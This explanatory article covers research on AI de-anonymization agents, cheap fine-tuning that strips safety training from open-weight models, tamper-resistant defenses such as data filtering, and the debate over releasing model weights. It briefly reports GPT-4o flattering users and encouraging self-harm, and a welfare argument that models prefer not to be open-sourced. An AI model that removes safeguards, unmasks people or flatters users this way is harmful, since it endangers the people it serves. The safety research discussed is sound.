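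The team ran one test on people whose names had been withheld. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. It named 11, and the team judged 9 of these to be right, though it had no confirmed identities to check them against. Tianshi Li had earlier identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same interviews. Redaction can be more effective in other kinds of text. In a 2024 study by Nyffenegger and colleagues, even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

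#### Precautions and defenses

ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study. The team named nobody, ran no tests on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts, and withheld its agent, matching code and processed data. Its policy was not to unmask people, but it made an exception for the interviews and defended this by noting that Li had already carried out a similar attack. It decided to publish because anyone moderately skilled could already do the same with available models, and users needed to know this.

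Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can collect user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk downloads. AI companies could watch for misuse and train models to refuse, but the researchers doubt this would work, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. The models they name in these experiments were all hosted, so the companies at least had a chance to notice. They advise users to assume that someone can link their pseudonymous accounts to them, and that every personal detail they post makes this easier.

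## The argument against releasing powerful open-weight models

In his October 2023 post about the LoRA experiments, Lermen urged Meta to reconsider releasing its powerful models. His message was that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution." The argument has four premises:

- Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training, and this will stay true for the foreseeable future.
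- Nobody can recall the weights after a release.
- Later models will be able to do more harm. People already used models to write objectionable text, and they might use future ones to make biological weapons.
- Some users will apply no safeguards at all, so safety methods that rely on a responsible user won't stop them.

Lermen granted that open weights have significant benefits, above all for alignment research that needs direct access to a model, but he judged that future releases would do more harm than good. He thought that releasing a model able to defeat all of humanity would make an existential catastrophe almost certain. In the LoRA paper and *BadLlama*, he and his co-authors asked only that developers assess what fine-tuning could do to a model before releasing it, which would still allow them to publish the weights.

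The experiments directly show only how easily safety training can be removed. Yang and colleagues had similar evidence in the same month and still supported open releases, provided that developers filtered dangerous text out of the training data and built stronger safeguards. The argument against release therefore depends largely on whether such safeguards can work.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

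In 2023 Lermen wasn't sure anyone could build safety training that survives LoRA. The only attempt he knew of used a small model of a different kind. Many teams have tried since, mostly by adding defenses to a finished model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the results. Researchers often report that their own defenses hold against thousands of harmful examples. But when other teams attacked these defenses, even the best failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Defenses that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

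Filtering the training data has worked better than adding defenses to finished models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents containing several terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions related to biological weapons. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant scientific text, over ten times as many as the defenses added to finished models.

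That is a real improvement, but 10,000 steps cost little. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which probably costs no more than the $200 that Lermen and his co-authors spent. An attacker would also have to collect the right text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. The filtered models could also still answer a question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second defense helped with this, but nothing that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They point out that someone who can find the right passage may gain little from the model.

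Researchers still disagreed about filtering in late 2026. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested one of the same filtered models and concluded that its resistance did not come from the missing knowledge and that an attacker could easily get around it. Their attacks were much shorter than the longest ones in *Deep Ignorance*, so they don't show how well the model would resist an attack of 10,000 steps. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and trained models to do badly on medical text while they learned from everything else. Raising a very small model, with 1 billion weights, to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*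 (2026) describes filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but still calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

Filtering is also useful only for some risks. According to Casper and colleagues, it works best for whole scientific fields and does not make tendencies such as refusing harmful requests harder to remove. It could do little about phishing, which mostly takes ordinary writing skill, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work. Filtering out only part of the relevant text may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets when it trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as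 o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount.

So Lermen's premise that safety training can be removed cheaply still holds for refusals, but it is weaker for specialist knowledge that a developer has kept out of the model. But he also argued that because a release is permanent, a safe open-weight model would have to withstand every tampering method anyone invents later. No safeguard can meet that standard, and Casper and colleagues aim only to make tampering burdensome enough to deter people. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage the few who persist could do.

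### After the weights are out

Nobody seriously disputes that releasing a model's weights is permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

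The best reply is that nobody needs to recall a dangerous model if others can stop the harm. Ben Brooks makes this argument in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Brooks formerly led public policy at Stability AI, a company known for an open image generator, and AI Frontiers lists him as a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He points out that banks can block payments, social media platforms can remove content, security companies can fix software flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. All of them can act without the cooperation of the person running the model, so this reply also addresses the worry about users who apply no safeguards.

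Checks outside the model work better against some crimes than others. A scammer has to get money out of a bank and a bomb-maker has to buy materials, which gives others a chance to stop them. Someone who unmasks a pseudonymous critic needs only public posts and a computer, so others have little chance to intervene. If an attack could kill very large numbers of people, even one failure of these checks would be too many.

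### How much danger does a release add?

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already cause with other tools, such as search engines, hosted models and older open-weight models. A dangerous model can still have a low marginal risk if criminals already have an equally capable tool.

One commenter raised the question of marginal risk by asking Lermen whether a false pretext would get the same help from a hosted chatbot. Lermen doubted that pretexts would work for the worst requests. He also expected hosted models to become much easier to defend than open ones, which anyone could make unsafe again with brief fine-tuning. The commenter thought jailbreaks would be fairly easy to prevent, but that training a model to resist clever pretexts might be as hard as making it resist fine-tuning. They agreed with Lermen that releasing weights was reckless,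 but doubted that it gave attackers much yet and thought that might take another generation or two of models.

Later evidence suggests that the risk added by open weights varies by task. In Lermen's phishing studies, hosted models wrote scam e-mails when the request didn't call them that, so open weights added little. Open weights could add more risk in biology, because developers of hosted models now guard it closely. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites how readily Anthropic's Claude Fable refuses biology questions. As these safeguards improve, an open-weight model with the same knowledge but no safeguards would add more risk, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

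Lermen's premise that stronger models will be more dangerous has some experimental support. For *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI tested five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. They multiplied each model's score by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. Once they had removed the models' refusals, this product grew significantly with model size, as it had in the similar biology test on Llama models.

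The measure is crude. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew no chemistry but never refused would score about 0.25 by guessing. Answering exam questions also falls far short of making a weapon. And the test measures everything a model can do, including what a criminal could have got elsewhere, without separating the two. The results do support a narrower point that matters for Lermen's argument: removing refusals from a larger model releases more knowledge.

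### The case for openness

Brooks worries most about concentration of power. If only a few companies offer the best models, everyone else will have to rent them on those companies' terms, which he calls "digital feudalism". With the weights, users can test a model for hidden flaws, adapt it to their own work and keep their data private. He counts more than 160,000 published variants of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The fear of dependence also matters commercially. In October 2026 the French company Mistral was pitching its open-weight Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

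Brooks compares open models to open-source software, which runs much of the world's computing. Lermen had rejected this comparison in 2023, saying that programmers can read source code, find a bug and submit a correction, but nobody can do that with a model's 70 billion numbers. He is right about the difference, but it doesn't affect Brooks's point about dependence, because a business that has the weights can keep using them whatever the developer decides.

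Brooks also wants governments to permit open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of harm. In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. For hacking, that claim was soon out of date. By the time of *Open Questions On Open Weights*, AI models had become very good at hacking, and the industry expected open-weight models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Brooks would accept a requirement for outside testing before release and a documented decision. This is close to what Lermen and his co-authors asked for in their papers, but far from what Lermen asked for in the post.

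In 2023, an alignment researcher put much more weight on research access than Lermen did. The researcher argued that progress on alignment comes mostly from people tinkering with real models. The big AI companies employed perhaps a few hundred people on alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work inside), while far more academics and hobbyists could contribute if they had the weights. Closing off the weights would slow alignment more than capabilities, because most alignment methods require looking inside a model or altering it, whereas companies can build products and do much of their capabilities work without anyone else's weights. Lermen's own 2023 experiments illustrate the value of access, since he could not have done them without Meta's release.

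That researcher made the argument conditional on open models staying well behind the leading labs, and would have changed sides if open models began to advance the state of the art. The Astral Codex Ten post also relies on a lag, putting the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones. That would give the closed models' developers, and the closed models themselves if they are aligned, six months to warn people and prepare defenses.

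The lag depends on the task. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it published comparisons with other models. On the coding test DeepSWE, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, ahead of the hosted Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). On a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%, Kimi 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%. A single figure of six months doesn't show this variation, and there may be little time to prepare for the capabilities that open models gain first.

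*Open Questions On Open Weights* takes no side on a ban. It predicts that governments will ignore the danger until criminals do serious damage with an open-weight model, and then overreact, so it argues that safety advocates would waste their influence by fighting for a ban now. Bioterrorism is the harder case, but most attempts so far have killed nobody, and AI should make attackers slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective. The post acknowledges that AI could improve so fast that no small attack comes first.

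Lermen's point that released models cannot be recalled is a more serious problem for this plan than the post suggests. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but the model used in the attack would still be on thousands of computers. Waiting is reasonable if the first model to cause alarm can do only limited damage, but not if it can cause a catastrophe, and nobody can know which is true without testing models before release.

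### Model welfare

In *Model welfare and open source* (November 2025), Lermen added a separate argument, that release could harm the models themselves. He argued that AI systems with goals will generally prefer not to have their weights released, because they would lose their autonomy and strangers could change their values. If they are also conscious and able to suffer, then in his view people have a moral obligation to respect that preference. He illustrated this with the story of Miguel, a man whose brain scan leaks and is used to run millions of copies of him for menial labor and experiments, which the copies cannot refuse or escape by dying.

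Lermen thought that consciousness on a computer is possible in theory, though he did not claim that current models are conscious. He also thought that keeping weights secure preserves the option of treating a model well later. In a small test, he asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether they would want to be open-sourced, in some cases after telling them Miguel's story. In longer conversations, GPT-5 said that a system with subjective experience should prefer controlled access. This is very weak evidence of what any model wants, because Lermen first asked the models about their own sentience to get them to engage with the subject, his prompts pressed them somewhat to answer, and the story pointed to one conclusion.

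A commenter made a similar complaint and gave the opposing argument. In the commenter's view, a company that keeps its weights private can retire or delete a model, alter its values, or let people abuse it on a larger scale. People who abuse an open model would probably move on to newer ones, while those who care about it could keep it running. The commenter also thought an open model could more easily become autonomous.

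The objection weakens Lermen's claim about what a model would prefer, since a model might reasonably fear deletion more than copying. His point about keeping options open is stronger, though it also counts against a company deleting its only copy of a model. For now the argument adds little to the case against open weights, because it depends on whether models can suffer, which nobody knows how to test. If they can, the argument would matter a great deal, because people could run so many copies.

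### What governments and developers did

Governments have not followed the advice in Lermen's post. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models rather than restrict them. A year later, in *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no common standard for deciding which models are safe to release. The European Union had just published a voluntary code that advises developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release. In the United States, President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting for advanced AI. Özcan and colleagues proposed that a model's openness should depend on demonstrated safety, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Brooks would put it on the regulator.

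Industry has moved further from Lermen's position. In 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

The papers' more modest request has had some success. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it as an attacker might, assuming strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, far more than Lermen had spent. They reduced its refusals to nearly zero, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. The altered model was weaker overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High"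 means that a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group agreed that the altered model did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking.

OpenAI also considered marginal risk. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The altered version generally did slightly better than its open rivals, but Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the rivals in the same way, so the true difference was probably smaller. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge a single release, but it is flawed as a general rule because every release raises the baseline for the next one. The total danger could keep growing even if each model added only a little. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed risk level guards against this, provided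 the company sets the level sensibly and sticks to it.

These tests are the closest any developer has come to what Lermen and his co-authors requested, and few others reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned safety-related curation of training data, but only that for gpt-oss included tests of a tampered model. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

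It is unclear whether Mistral or Amazon tested maliciously fine-tuned versions of their models, as OpenAI had, before their big releases of late 2026. Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on October 6 and released the weights later that month. A preview lets a developer find problems while it can still fix them, but it can't show what people will do once they can alter the model. Mistral promoted the release for coding and defensive security, and Amazon promoted Ergo for its speed, its cost and the control that open weights give customers.
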